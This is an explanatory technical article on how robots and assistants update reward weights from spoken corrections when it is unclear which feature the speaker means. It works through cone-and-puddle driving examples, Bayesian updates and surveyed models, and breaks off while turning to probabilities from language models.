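# Learning reward weights from language when it is unclear which feature the speaker means

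## How an utterance changes reward weights

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or software agent infers what a person wants from what that person does or says, instead of pursuing a goal that an engineer fixed in advance. The system has a reward function that scores every possible course of action, and it chooses the one with the highest score. In much of the research, people teach the system by demonstrating a task, ranking alternatives or physically pushing a robot onto a better path. Speech is another attractive source of information because people already correct each other by talking.

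A passenger who tells a self-driving car "stay away from that" wants the car to give something nearby more room, but the words do not specify what "that" is. Before the car's software can use the remark to change the reward function, it has to determine which measurable property of its driving the passenger meant. This step is called grounding. A mistake in it, called misgrounding, adds a preference the passenger does not hold to the reward function, which affects how the car drives from then on.

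### Features, weights and a belief about them

A feature is a measurable property of behaviour that the reward depends on, such as distance to a traffic cone. In one example, a car is about to pass a construction site, with a cone on one side of its path and a puddle on the other. The passenger says "stay away from that" and means the cone. The scene comes from the driving experiments in *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a system that learns from steering corrections and speech together. The simulated car tracked up to six features: distance to cones, to puddles and to other cars, position in the lane, risk of leaving the road, and speed. *QuickLAP* scales each feature so that its best value is 1 and it falls towards 0 as the situation gets worse, so a high cone feature means that the car is well clear of the cone.

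The reward is a weighted sum of the features. With only the cone and the puddle in play, the reward of a route $\xi$ is

$$R_\theta(\xi) = \theta_{\text{cone}}\,\Phi_{\text{cone}}(\xi) + \theta_{\text{puddle}}\,\Phi_{\text{puddle}}(\xi)$$

where each $\Phi$ is the value of a feature along the route and each $\theta$ is a reward weight, a number for how much that feature counts and in which direction. Since these features measure clearance, a positive weight makes the car keep its distance and a negative weight draws it closer.

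Suppose the car can take a wide route, which stays well clear of the cone but clips the puddle (cone 0.9, puddle 0.3), or a close route, which avoids the puddle but passes near the cone (cone 0.5, puddle 0.9). If the passenger's true weights are 1.6 for the cone and 0 for the puddle, the wide route scores 1.44 and the close one 0.80, so the car should take the wide route. Doubling both weights would double both scores without changing the choice, so what matters is the ratio between the weights. Abi Nader and colleagues gave the simulated passenger in their cone-and-puddle test a weight of 20 on the cone and 1 on the puddle. That passenger prefers to avoid the puddle but will drive through it to avoid the cone.

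Real preferences are surely less tidy than a weighted sum, but the form is still used because a robot that learns on the job gets only a few corrections. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which presents a system called FLEX, argues that so little data can determine only a reward with few dimensions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same sum and notes that its features may come from an engineer, from training data or from a language model. The form also works outside robotics. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) applies it to an assistant that books flights, with eight features such as carrier and price.

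The car does not know the passenger's weights, so it keeps a probability distribution over them. This is usually a Gaussian, or bell curve, for each weight, with the mean as the current best guess and the variance as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the two weights start out independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The car then has no information about whether the passenger cares about cones or puddles, and each weight has about a 95% chance of lying between −2 and 2.

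### The single-parse update

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, worked out how to use free-form remarks to update a belief about reward weights. They built a two-player game in which a learner steered a robot around a screen and collected coloured shapes without seeing what the shapes were worth. A teacher could see the values and typed comments after each round. They first recorded 104 pairs of people playing ten rounds each, which produced 1,040 messages, and then replaced the human learner with software.

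An off-the-shelf sentiment analyser first scores each remark for positivity between −1 and 1, and the learner multiplies the score by 30. A classifier then sorts the remark by form, which determines the features the sentiment applies to. Evaluative feedback ("Keep it up excellent") is about what the learner has just done, so the sentiment applies to every feature of the objects the learner just collected. Imperative feedback ("Top left would have been better") is about what the learner should have done, so the sentiment applies to the features of the objects in that corner. Descriptive feedback ("I think Yellow is bad") names the features directly. In the games between people, 63% of rounds contained evaluative remarks, 34% descriptive ones and 6% imperative ones.

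The learner writes the target features as a list of numbers $f$, one per feature, with zeros for everything the remark is not about. It then treats the sentiment $\zeta$ as a noisy measurement of the weights on those features:

$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(f^\top \theta,\ \sigma^2)$$

This is Bayesian linear regression, and the new belief follows in closed form. If the old belief has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ (a table of the variances, and of how errors in one weight go with errors in another), then

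$$\Sigma_{\text{new}}^{-1} = \Sigma^{-1} + \frac{f f^\top}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \Sigma_{\text{new}}\left(\Sigma^{-1}\mu + \frac{f\,\zeta}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

*Receding Horizon Curiosity* (2019) gives the same two equations for a different learning problem and notes that the result of one update can serve as the starting belief for the next. A system can therefore process remarks as they arrive.

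When $f$ picks out a single feature, the update is simple enough to do by hand. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that in the one-dimensional case, precisions (one divided by the variance) add, and the new mean is the average of the old mean and the observation, weighted by their precisions. Suppose "stay away from that" counts as an observation of +2 with variance 0.25 on whichever feature the software chooses. The starting precision is 1 and the remark adds 4, so the new precision is 5 and the variance falls from 1 to 0.2. The new mean is (1 × 0 + 4 × 2) / 5 = 1.6. If the software chose the cone, the car has the weights it should have and takes the wide route.

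The observation is positive here because the feature is clearance. In the shape game, a feature marked the presence of something, so a complaint about yellow had to produce a negative observation. A system has to infer the correct sign as well as the correct feature, and it is easy to get the sign wrong for "stay away".

The difficulty starts with matching "that" to a feature. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) distinguishes instructions, which tell a listener to take a specific action, from descriptions, which give information about the reward function. The passenger's remark is phrased as an instruction but works mostly as a description. The classifier of Sumers and colleagues was trained on 685 labelled remarks and reached a weighted F1 score of .86, where 1 would be perfect, so it sometimes got the form wrong even in a simple game. If it correctly classifies the remark as descriptive,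 the software then searches the remark for feature names, using patterns that match words such as "pink" or "magenta". Sumers and colleagues had picked shapes and colours with easy names, and their teachers used predictable words, but "that" matches none of the patterns.

So a car needs another way to choose. It could take the nearest object, or it could give a language model the remark and a description of the scene, as Abi Nader and colleagues do. A similar problem comes up when a person corrects a robot by pushing it, since one push usually changes several features. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which updating only the feature that changed most reduced unintended learning.

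A single-parse update takes the most likely grounding, however it was chosen, and changes the weights as if that grounding were certain. The alternative is to average over the possible groundings, weighted by their probability. The regression above treats $f$ as known. Its noise term $\sigma^2$ allows for a passenger who sounds more or less upset than they are, but not for one who was talking about something else.

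Sumers and colleagues chose settings that make the commitment stronger than in the cone-and-puddle example. They started each weight with a variance of 25, which fitted objects worth between −10 and 10, and gave each remark a noise variance of only 0.5. Their analyser scored "The light-blue squares are high valued" at +13. By the one-dimensional formula, that remark alone moves the weight on light-blue squares 98% of the way to +13, to about 12.7, which is more than any object in the game was worth. Learning this fast suits a ten-round game with clear vocabulary, but it also means that one misread remark can almost entirely determine a weight.

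### What a wrong parse does to the weights

If the software decides that the passenger meant the puddle, the puddle's weight moves to 1.6 with variance 0.2, and the cone's stays at 0 with variance 1. The wide route scores 0.48 and the close route 1.44, so the car drives right past the cone that the passenger had just complained about.

A few streets later the passenger says "keep clear of the cone", and this time the software interprets the remark correctly. The cone's weight rises to 1.6, the same as the puddle's. The puddle's weight does not change, because the two weights were independent at the start and each remark affected only one of them. The wide route scores 1.92 and the close route 2.24, so the car still takes the close route past the cone.

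The error in the variance is arguably worse than the error in the mean. The car's belief puts the puddle weight between about 0.7 and 2.5 with 95% probability, but the true value, 0, is more than three and a half standard deviations from the mean. The remark had nothing to do with puddles, yet it narrowed the belief about their weight, which slows every later correction. Suppose the passenger then says clearly that puddles don't matter, and the software treats this as an observation of 0 for the puddle weight with the usual variance of 0.25. The mean drops to 0.89. A second such remark lowers it to 0.62, and it takes nine in total to get below 0.2, which is more than any passenger is likely to make.

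The error can also compound, because a passenger who sees the car drift towards the cone may well repeat the same words. If the software again takes them to mean the puddle, the puddle's weight rises to 1.78 and its variance falls to 0.11.

Sumers and colleagues also tested a "pragmatic" version of their learner, which adds two assumptions about how people talk. The first is that a remark with no detectable sentiment is mildly positive. The learner scores such a remark +15, so it takes "pink circles" on its own to mean that pink circles are good. In the car example, a neutral statement about puddles could therefore raise the puddle's weight when the passenger meant to lower it. The second assumption is that people mention the features that matter, so unmentioned features probably don't. After each update, the learner makes a second one, with a strongly negative observation of −30 on every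 feature the remark did not mention.

This rule helped with live teachers, but it relies on the software correctly identifying what the teacher mentioned. If the parse is wrong, the rule also penalizes the feature the teacher meant. Applied to the car, with −2 in place of −30, the rule gives the following.

| Belief after each remark, as mean (variance) | Cone, literal update | Puddle, literal update | Cone, pragmatic rule | Puddle, pragmatic rule |
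|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remark | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |
| "Stay away from that", misread as the puddle | 0 (1) | 1.6 (0.2) | −1.6 (0.2) | 1.6 (0.2) |
| "Keep clear of the cone", read correctly | 1.6 (0.2) | 1.6 (0.2) | 0 (0.11) | 0 (0.11) |

After the misreading, the pragmatic rule gives the cone a weight of −1.6, and a negative weight on clearance rewards the car for getting close. When the later remark is parsed correctly, its update and the mistaken one cancel out, so both weights return to 0. The variances, however, have shrunk to 0.11, which amounts to fairly high confidence that the passenger doesn't care about cones or puddles. The rule would do better with a long list of features and mostly correct parses, and a weaker negative update would do less harm. But the same step helps when the parse is right and does damage when it is wrong.

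### Ways to misread a remark

The puddle error is the simplest kind, in which the speaker means one feature on the system's list and the software chooses another. It is most likely when two features change together. The car must move towards the puddle to get away from the cone, so even a passenger who grabs the wheel changes both features. The same problem arises in flight booking. In Lin and colleagues' example, a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight", which happens to be expensive. A system that learns only from the chosen flight may conclude that the customer likes paying more, although the customer may have accepted the price to get the airline.

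Vaguer words make the choice harder. Abi Nader and colleagues tried six phrasings of the same wish in their driving simulator, with a simulated passenger who also steered away from the cone. They measured the gap between learned and true weights after scaling both to the same length. "Steer clear of the cone" left an error of 0.17, "Stay away from that thing" 0.21 and "Be careful" 0.28, while steering alone left about 0.51. Even the vaguest remark was much better than none, at least when the software also had the steering data. In a separate test, they withheld the steering and the current weights from the language model, and it could no longer work out what vague remarks such as "Careful!" meant.

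The software can also mistake the scope of a remark. The passenger may have meant this cone, all cones, or anything in the road. If they meant every obstacle and the software updates only the cone's weight, the puddle's weight stays at 0 with variance 1. The car will drive through the next puddle, but the next remark can easily correct the puddle's weight because its variance is still high.

Reading too much into the remark does more harm. Suppose the passenger meant only the cone, but the software takes "that" to mean both obstacles. Sumers and colleagues scale $f$ so that its entries add up to 1, which gives each feature one half, and the remark becomes an observation of +2 on the average of the two weights. Each weight moves to 1.33. The regression also gives the weights a negative covariance, so if one turns out higher than expected, the other is probably lower. When the passenger later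 names the cone, the cone's weight rises to 1.82 and the puddle's falls to 1.09, even though the passenger didn't mention the puddle. This partial correction could not happen if the software had chosen the puddle alone, but it still leaves the puddle with a weight the passenger never intended.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* treats the scope of a feature as a separate problem. In its example, a robot carrying coffee hears "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", and FLEX infers that the robot should avoid electronics in general. In a simulated grid world where the only fault was a feature with too narrow a scope, FLEX scored .91 on a scale from 0 for the worst route to 1 for the best possible reward. A rival method that can only add new features scored .59, though it was perfect on the task that needed only a new feature. FLEX relies on a language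 model's common sense to broaden features, which, according to the paper, breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, FLEX would misread someone who wants to protect only the laptop and doesn't mind if an old phone gets wet.

A speaker may also mean something the system has no feature for. Suppose the passenger is worried about a worker kneeling behind the cone. Abi Nader and colleagues' six driving features do not include people on foot. Software that must choose from its list will probably choose the cone, and the car will seem to respond correctly at first, because giving the cone more room also gives the worker more room. The mistake shows up when the car meets a worker with no cone in front of them. Software that is allowed to match nothing sets every entry of $f$ to zero, so the regression leaves all the weights unchanged. This avoids learning the wrong weight,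 but the passenger's utterance has no effect.

When the feature a speaker means is missing from the robot's list, more remarks don't help, because the system can only match them to features already on the list. The system has to add the missing feature. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, a person guides the robot along a few paths from where that feature is strong to where it is weak, and a neural network learns the feature from those paths. FLEX asks a language model whether the existing features cover the correction and, if they don't, has it name a new one and write the code that computes it. FLEX then sets the weights from demonstrations and ignores what the words imply about them, so "Stay even further away from the laptop" changes nothing if the laptop is already on the list. The language model answers only yes or no about coverage, without a probability.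 If it wrongly answers yes, FLEX treats the remark as being about features the robot already has.

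## Modelling which feature the speaker means

The single-parse update goes wrong because nothing in the regression allows for a mistaken choice of feature. One remedy is to treat the grounding as a second unknown, $z$, and to hold a belief about it alongside the belief about the weights. When the car hears an utterance $u$ in a context $c$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta, z \mid u, c) \;\propto\; p(u \mid z, \theta, c)\; p(z \mid c)\; p(\theta)$$

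This joint model gives a probability to every combination of a grounding and a set of weights. The last factor, $p(\theta)$, is the belief about the weights before the remark, which in the running example is one bell curve for the cone and another for the puddle. The middle factor, $p(z \mid c)$, is how likely the passenger was to bring up each feature, judged from the scene alone (what is close by, where the car is heading, where the passenger is looking). A system can learn which of these signs to rely on. *A Bayesian Framework for Cross-Situational Word-Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and Black, 2007) extended a model of how infants learn words so that it also learned which social cues indicate what a speaker is referring to. The first factor, $p(u \mid z, \theta, c)$, is the utterance likelihood, the probability that a passenger with this feature in mind and these weights would use these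 words.

The car needs a belief about the weights alone, so it sums over the groundings:

$$p(\theta \mid u, c) = \sum_z p(z \mid u, c)\; p(\theta \mid z, u, c)$$

Each term is the belief that a single-parse update would produce if the car were sure of one grounding, multiplied by that grounding's probability. The single-parse update keeps only the largest term and sets its probability to 1.

The probability of a grounding, in turn, depends on what the car already believes about the weights:

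$$p(z \mid u, c) \;\propto\; p(z \mid c) \int p(u \mid z, \theta, c)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

The integral measures how well the remark fits the current belief. Suppose the puddle is nearer than the cone, so that, judging by the scene, the passenger has a 70% chance of meaning the puddle and a 30% chance of meaning the cone. The passenger said earlier that puddles don't matter, so both weights have mean 0, but the puddle's has variance 0.2 and the cone's still has variance 1. Now the passenger says "stay away from that", which again counts as an observation of +2 with noise variance 0.25. If the remark is about the cone, the predicted observation has variance 1.25, and +2 is within two standard deviations of the mean. If it is about the puddle, the variance is 0.45, and +2 is about three standard deviations from the mean. The remark is therefore about ten times as likely under the cone reading,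 which raises the probability of the cone from 30% to 82%, whereas software that used only the scene and the words would have picked the puddle.

### One feature or several

In the simplest version, $z$ is one of the $K$ features, which gives six options for the driving simulator. But people often mention several features at once. One customer in the flight-booking data of Lin and colleagues asked for "one stop that is short", and another mentioned carriers, price and stops in a single message. To cover such remarks, $z$ has to be a feature mask, which marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant. There are $2^K$ masks, which is 64 for the six driving features and 256 for the eight flight features.

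A model with masks also needs an assumption about how many features people tend to mean, and treating all masks as equally likely is a worse choice than it sounds. Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Using Speakers' Referential Intentions to Model Early Cross-Situational Word Learning*, made that choice in a model of infants learning nouns. For each sentence a mother speaks, their model sums over every subset of the objects in view that she might be talking about, and gives all subsets the same prior probability. The likelihood still favours small subsets somewhat, because it averages the probability of a word over the intended objects. If the mother means three toys, one of them a pig, the word "pig" gets only a third of the probability it would get if she meant the pig alone.

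This is not enough in the car example. Only six of the 64 masks pick out a single feature, and when the passenger says "keep clear of the cone", the same arithmetic leaves about 10% on the cone alone and 90% on the cone plus at least one feature the passenger never mentioned. Giving each feature an independent one-in-six chance of being relevant works much better. Before any words, 40% of the probability is on single features, 33% on none and 20% on pairs. After the word "cone", the cone alone has 60%. A reward learner should probably favour small masks even more strongly, since each extra feature in the mask adds a weight that may change for no reason.

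### Why a speaker picks one feature over another

People complain about things they care about, and they complain when the robot is getting those things wrong. Writing the middle factor as $p(z \mid c)$ therefore wrongly implies that what the passenger talks about is unrelated to what the passenger wants.

The second half of this is easy to use because the car has information about its own behaviour. On the close route, the car falls 0.5 short of the best possible value on the cone but only 0.1 short on the puddle. If passengers mention a feature in proportion to its room for improvement, there is an 83% probability that "stay away from that" refers to the cone, before taking any reward weights into account.

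The first half makes the grounding depend on the unknown weights, so $p(z \mid \theta, c)$ replaces $p(z \mid c)$. Lin and colleagues found some evidence for this in the flight game, where customers tended to mention the most extreme features of the reward function they had to communicate. With this dependence in the model, a remark about the cone also suggests that the other weights are smaller. The pragmatic rule from the shape game, which penalises every unmentioned feature, is a crude version of this inference, and after a wrong parse it penalised the feature the passenger meant. A joint model reduces this error because it applies the penalty separately under each reading. If the puddle reading has 20% probability, the penalty on the cone applies to only a fifth of the belief.

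Letting $z$ depend on $\theta$ makes the computation harder, because the resulting factor is generally not a bell curve in $\theta$. The closed-form regression therefore no longer gives the exact answer, even for a single grounding.

The same habit affects how much information a repeated remark adds. Lin and colleagues observed that customers kept returning to the same salient features from round to round, so the information in their remarks was correlated. A model that treats each mention as an independent measurement will underestimate the uncertainty in the weight. In the running example, such a model cuts the variance from 0.2 to 0.11 after a second "keep clear of the cone", although the passenger may only be repeating the first remark.

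### Leaving room for a feature the system lacks

The missing-feature hypothesis adds a value of $z$ that means "none of these". Under this value, the words don't depend on any of the listed weights, so the belief about those weights doesn't change. If this value has 30% probability, the old belief makes up 30% of the final belief.

Such an option seems to matter in practice. The subsets in Frank and colleagues' model include the empty set, because parents often talk about things that are out of sight. They ran the model on two ten-minute videos of mothers and infants playing with toys, and 67% of the word-object pairs it learned were correct. The figure for the best rival model, which did not represent the speaker's intentions, was 15%. Frank and colleagues attributed the improvement partly to the empty set, which let the model discount sentences that weren't about anything in view, and partly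 to a separate allowance for words that don't refer to objects. They did not test the two separately, so it is unclear how much the empty set contributes on its own.

It is difficult for a reward learner to decide what to expect from a remark about an unknown feature. A reasonable choice is to treat it like a remark about a listed feature that the car has learned nothing about yet. Suppose the passenger has said twice that cones don't matter and twice that puddles don't, which puts both weights at 0 with variance 0.11. Based on the scene, the car assigns a 45% probability to the passenger meaning cones next, 45% to puddles, and 10% to "none of these". If the passenger then says "stay away from that", which counts as a +2, the remark is unlikely under either known weight, so the probability of a missing feature rises from 10% to 75%.

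The same numbers can arise from an earlier mistake, so that result isn't necessarily a success. After one misread remark and one correct one, the pragmatic rule also left both weights at 0 with variance 0.11, even though that passenger did care about the cone. A high probability for "none of these" can mean that a feature is missing or that the weights are wrong, and the car can't determine which from the remark alone.

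The worker kneeling behind the cone is a harder case. The cone explains the passenger's first remark well, so that remark is no evidence for a missing feature. A second remark, made after the car has given the cone plenty of room, might reveal the mistake. Suppose there is no puddle, and "none of these" has a fixed score of 0.1, which is compared with the room for improvement on the cone. At the first remark the scores are 0.5 for the cone and 0.1 for "none of these", which favours the cone by five to one. Once the car is on the wide route, the room for improvement on the cone is also 0.1, and the odds are even. But if the car has attributed the first remark to the cone, its weight there is now 1.6, and a second +2 is what that weight predicts. This raises the probability of the cone from 50% to 87%. Under the regression likelihood, then, a passenger who repeats the complaint because the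 car misunderstood makes the car more confident in that mistake. Avoiding this requires an utterance likelihood that accounts for what the words would change.

### Three models of how people choose words

The passenger in the *QuickLAP* test, whose weights are 20 on the cone and 1 on the puddle, might shout "Go through the puddle!" when the car is on the close route. The passenger would say this because it is the quickest way to get the car off its present path, not because they like puddles.

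The regression likelihood treats the remark as a noisy observation of a weight, here −2 on puddle clearance. The update moves that weight to −1.6, so the car will steer toward puddles on empty roads. Marginalizing over $z$ would not help, because the passenger did mean the puddle and the error is in what the likelihood infers from that. However, this likelihood needs no model of alternatives, routes or motives, and it keeps the update in closed form.

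A second approach comes from rational speech acts, a family of models from cognitive science that Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, review. The listener imagines a speaker who chooses words for their effect on a simple, literal-minded listener, and then reasons backwards from the words to the speaker's reasons. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, took the effect to be the reward that the listener's later actions earn. The speaker picks an utterance with probability

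$$S_1(u) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, U(u)\big), \qquad U = U_{\text{present}} + (H-1)\,U_{\text{future}}$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the reward from the listener's choice in the current situation, $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average reward over situations that may come up later, $\beta$ sets how reliably the speaker picks the best words, and $H$ is the speaker's horizon, the number of situations the speaker has in mind. A speaker with $H = 1$ cares only about what happens now.

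They simulated this with a foraging guide who tells a novice which mushrooms to pick. Each situation offered three of nine kinds of mushroom. The guide could give one of nine instructions ("pick this one") or one of 30 descriptions, which assigned a value from −2 to +2 to a single feature, such as a colour, and did not have to be true. Guides with a short horizon often gave instructions or exaggerated descriptions, while guides thinking more than two situations ahead used only descriptions when they had the choice. A short-horizon speaker would produce the shout about the puddle, and a listener who knows this can work out what it implies. With the route values from the running example, the wide route through the puddle beats the close one only if the cone's weight is more than 1.5 times the puddle's. The car should conclude only that the weights meet this condition, which is true of this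 passenger.

Lin and colleagues combine the two motives in one speaker:

$$p(u \mid \theta, c) = \alpha \sum_\xi p_{\text{refer}}(u \mid \xi, c)\; p_{\text{opt}}(\xi \mid \theta, c) \;+\; (1-\alpha)\; p_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

The first part models a speaker who wants an action. For each option $\xi$ (a flight, in Lin and colleagues' case), it multiplies the probability that the speaker would want that option by the probability that these words would pick it out, then sums over the options. The second part models a speaker who describes preferences regardless of the options available. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how nearsighted the speaker is, and Lin and colleagues fixed it at 0.5. For the shouting passenger, half the probability would go to the ratio between the weights and half to a taste for puddles, which is more accurate than the regression but less accurate than the short-horizon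 reading.

The evaluation used 2,568 messages from a game in which one person, who could see a hidden reward function, told another which flight to book. After reading the messages, each model had to pick the best of three flights in 1,000 new sets. The two-part model chose correctly 59.1% of the time, against 57.8% for a model with only the descriptive part and 52.8% for one with only the action part. Guessing would give 33%, and knowing three of the eight weights exactly would give 60.2%. Most of the benefit came from modelling what people said about their preferences, and adding the action part raised accuracy by 1.3 points. The test games were the 91 with the highest scores, played by the pairs who communicated best, so the results include few vaguer speakers.

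Two further checks suggest that the two-part model could be improved. An oracle that switched to whichever of the two single-part models did better in each round reached 62.9%, so knowing the speaker's motive for each message would have helped more than averaging the motives at a fixed 50%. The motive can be hard to identify, since a customer who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue or may only be using the name to point at a flight. In the other check, Lin and colleagues skipped the update in every round where the model had misjudged which flight the customer wanted, which its instruction-following part did in about a quarter of cases. Skipping these updates increased the two-part model's lead over the descriptive one after six messages by four points, to six. A deployed system can't do this, since it doesn't know when it has misread someone, but the result gives a rough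 idea of how much misreadings reduce performance.

The model of Lin and colleagues has no variable corresponding to $z$. It sums over flights, and the step from words to features happens inside a neural network that scores whole reward functions against whole messages. The network may well spread probability sensibly across reward functions when a message is ambiguous, but it can't provide, for example, a 70% probability that a remark was about price. A system would need that kind of estimate to ask a useful question.

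Both kinds of speaker model also need a list of things the speaker could have said instead, because they infer meaning from the speaker's choice. Sumers and colleagues used 39 possible utterances in the mushroom simulations. Lin and colleagues used the short messages without digits from their training data. A passenger in a real car can say anything, so any such list is an approximation.

### Averaging over an unknown horizon

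The mushroom simulations contain the most direct test of marginalizing over something hidden about the speaker. Sumers and colleagues first gave the listener the speaker's true horizon, and it did better than a literal listener, which does not reason about the speaker. The gain was largest when the horizon was short. They then fixed the speaker's horizon at 1 and had the listener assume values from 1 to 10. When the assumed horizon was longer than the speaker's, the listener inferred too much from the words and earned less in later situations than the literal listener.

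They then let the listener treat the horizon as unknown, with equal prior probability on 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, and sum over it:

$$p(\theta \mid u, c) \;\propto\; p(\theta) \sum_H p(H)\; S_1(u \mid \theta, c, H)$$

Here $S_1$ is the speaker defined above, with its dependence on the weights, situation and horizon made explicit. This listener drew more cautious conclusions than one who knew the horizon, and it avoided the losses caused by assuming the wrong horizon.

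A confident wrong assumption about the speaker's horizon does worse than not reasoning about the speaker, and averaging over the possible horizons removes most of that danger, though the listener learns less from each remark. One would hope to see the same pattern for features, but the result carries over only in part. Sumers and colleagues assumed that the listener always knew what the words referred to, which is exactly what is uncertain here. The speaker's true horizon was also among those the listener considered, whereas a car may not represent the feature a passenger means. And the listener's model of the speaker was exactly right apart from the horizon, because the speaker was a simulation built from the same equations.

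Assuming too long a horizon makes the listener generalize too far from a remark it has otherwise understood, whereas choosing the wrong feature puts the whole update on the wrong weight. This suggests that averaging over features should matter more than averaging over horizons, if the probabilities are reasonably accurate. Neither the horizon result nor anything else in these simulations shows that.

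### Where the parts come from

Work on robots that follow spoken commands supplied the idea of grounding as a probability. *Generalized Grounding Graphs* (Kollar, Tellex and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for forklifts, wheelchairs and small aircraft that splits a command such as "Put the tire pallet on the truck" into phrases and scores possible objects, places or paths for each phrase. Classifiers trained on labelled examples do the scoring. They correctly judged whether a noun phrase matched an object 91% of the time, and 70% of the time for phrases about places. The system then searches for the most probable set of groundings, keeping at most ten candidates per noun phrase, and acts on that set instead of averaging over the alternatives. This is sensible for a forklift, which has to pick up one pallet or another while a person can see if it's the wrong one, but a reward learner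 that makes the same kind of error keeps it in the weights.

*Temporal Grounding Graphs for Language Understanding with Accrued Visual-Linguistic Context* (Paul, Barbu and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that partly remembers its uncertainty from one sentence to the next. After hearing "the fruit and the box on the table are my snack", it can obey "pack up my snack". It keeps a probability for each such fact and sums over that earlier belief when it interprets the command. To keep this manageable, Paul and colleagues assumed that the facts are uncorrelated. If a car made the same assumption about an ambiguous remark, it would store "the passenger meant either the cone or the puddle" as two unrelated beliefs, that the cone may matter and that the puddle may matter. It could then no longer rule out the puddle on learning that the passenger meant the cone.

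The word-learning model of Frank and colleagues averages over the speaker's intention, which robotics systems tend to fix, but it then searches for the single most probable lexicon (the links between words and objects). In linguistics, Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*, instead model a listener who is unsure which lexicon the speaker is using and averages over the possibilities. They needed this to explain why, for instance, a long-winded phrase tends to suggest an unusual situation even when its literal meaning matches that of a shorter one. A lexicon belongs to the speaker and carries over from one sentence to the next, while an intention is new each time. A system therefore needs to infer the lexicon of a passenger who always says "thing" for cones, but the intention of a passenger who points at a cone.

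MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) introduced the approach of treating a sentence's meaning as a reward function in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*. Earlier systems mapped commands to sequences of actions, which stop working when, for example, furniture is moved. MacGlashan and colleagues trained their system on commands paired with demonstrations, and showed that the learned meanings carried over to new environments and to a robot with different actions. Because a demonstration can fit several tasks, training weights each candidate task by how probable the demonstration makes it. Lin and colleagues point out that this line of work uses clear commands such as "go to the red door" and learns about the reward only through the demonstrated actions.

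| Work | What is hidden | What the model sums over |
|---|---|---|
| Kollar and colleagues | The object, place or path behind each phrase | Nothing; it searches for the most probable set |
| Paul and colleagues | Groundings, and facts from earlier sentences | The earlier belief about the facts |
| Frank and colleagues | The lexicon and the objects the speaker intends | Every subset of the visible objects, including none; it keeps one lexicon |
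| Bergen and colleagues | The speaker's meaning and lexicon | Lexicons |
| MacGlashan and colleagues | The task, as a reward function | Candidate tasks, during training |
| Lin and colleagues | Reward weights and the option the speaker wants | Options |
| Sumers and colleagues, mushroom simulations | Reward weights and the speaker's horizon | Horizons |

None of these models sums over the features of a reward function. The word-learning model comes closest in form if features replace toys and reward weights replace the lexicon, but it was not designed for driving.

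### A posterior over feature sets, and one answer

FLEX comes close to the joint model on paper. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* starts from a person who watches the robot's path, compares it with the path they had in mind, and says something about the difference. Both paths depend on features and weights, so the correction $\ell$ depends on both too. The paper then drops the weights, on the assumption that words reveal which features matter but not how much, and writes

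$$P(\Phi^* \mid \Phi^k, \ell^k) \;\propto\; P(\ell^k \mid \Phi^*, \Phi^k)\; P(\Phi^* \mid \Phi^k)$$

where $\Phi^k$ is the robot's feature set after $k$ corrections and $\Phi^*$ is the person's. The prior is uniform, so the robot's current features don't make any set more or less likely.

This is a posterior over feature sets, but FLEX never computes it. The person could care about anything that someone could describe, so there is no finite list of sets to compute it over. Instead, a language model proposes the single set that seems to explain the correction best. It adds or widens features where needed, then marks each feature 1 or 0 for relevance, which gives a feature mask without probabilities. Similarly, the test of whether the features suffice gives a yes or no instead of a probability that a feature is missing.

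Under the prompt for new features, the language model must choose only the most likely object when a correction has several possible explanations, so it commits to a single parse in the cone-and-puddle scene.

FLEX is partly protected against mistakenly added features because it learns the weights from demonstrations, and demonstrations that ignore a feature should leave its weight near zero. The prompts also include all earlier corrections, so a person can say "Ignore what I said about the bowl, just avoid the laptop" and have the bowl removed. Neither helps if the language model picks the wrong new feature and leaves out the right one, or masks a feature the person cares about, and demonstrations can't put a weight on a missing feature.

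The paper reports error rates for each step, run by itself 105 times in a simulated grid world: 8.6% for adding a feature, 5.7% for widening one and 3.8% for masking. If the errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one. The whole system still scored .99 or better in six of the seven scenarios, over five runs each, so some errors probably didn't change the best route. The corrections were also clear, such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove", so we can infer little from these error rates about ambiguous ones like "stay away from that". Even a careful observer of the scene would be unsure what "that" means, and a language model that can only name its most likely feature can't pass that doubt on to the weights.

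## Getting probabilities over meanings from a language model

Unlike FLEX, the joint model needs a probability for every candidate feature. This can be either $p(z \mid u)$, the probability of a reading given the words, or $p(u \mid z)$, the probability of the words given a reading. Both also depend on the context $c$, which the notation omits. A language model can supply either one, but a system that treats one as the other will compute the wrong belief.

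### Four ways to get the numbers

The simplest way is to give the model the remark, the scene and the list of features, and ask it to write a probability next to each feature. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, did this with a puzzle game in which a person describes one of 24 pieces and a model has to pick it. They asked for a probability for each piece in a separate call, which had no effect on the model's choice.

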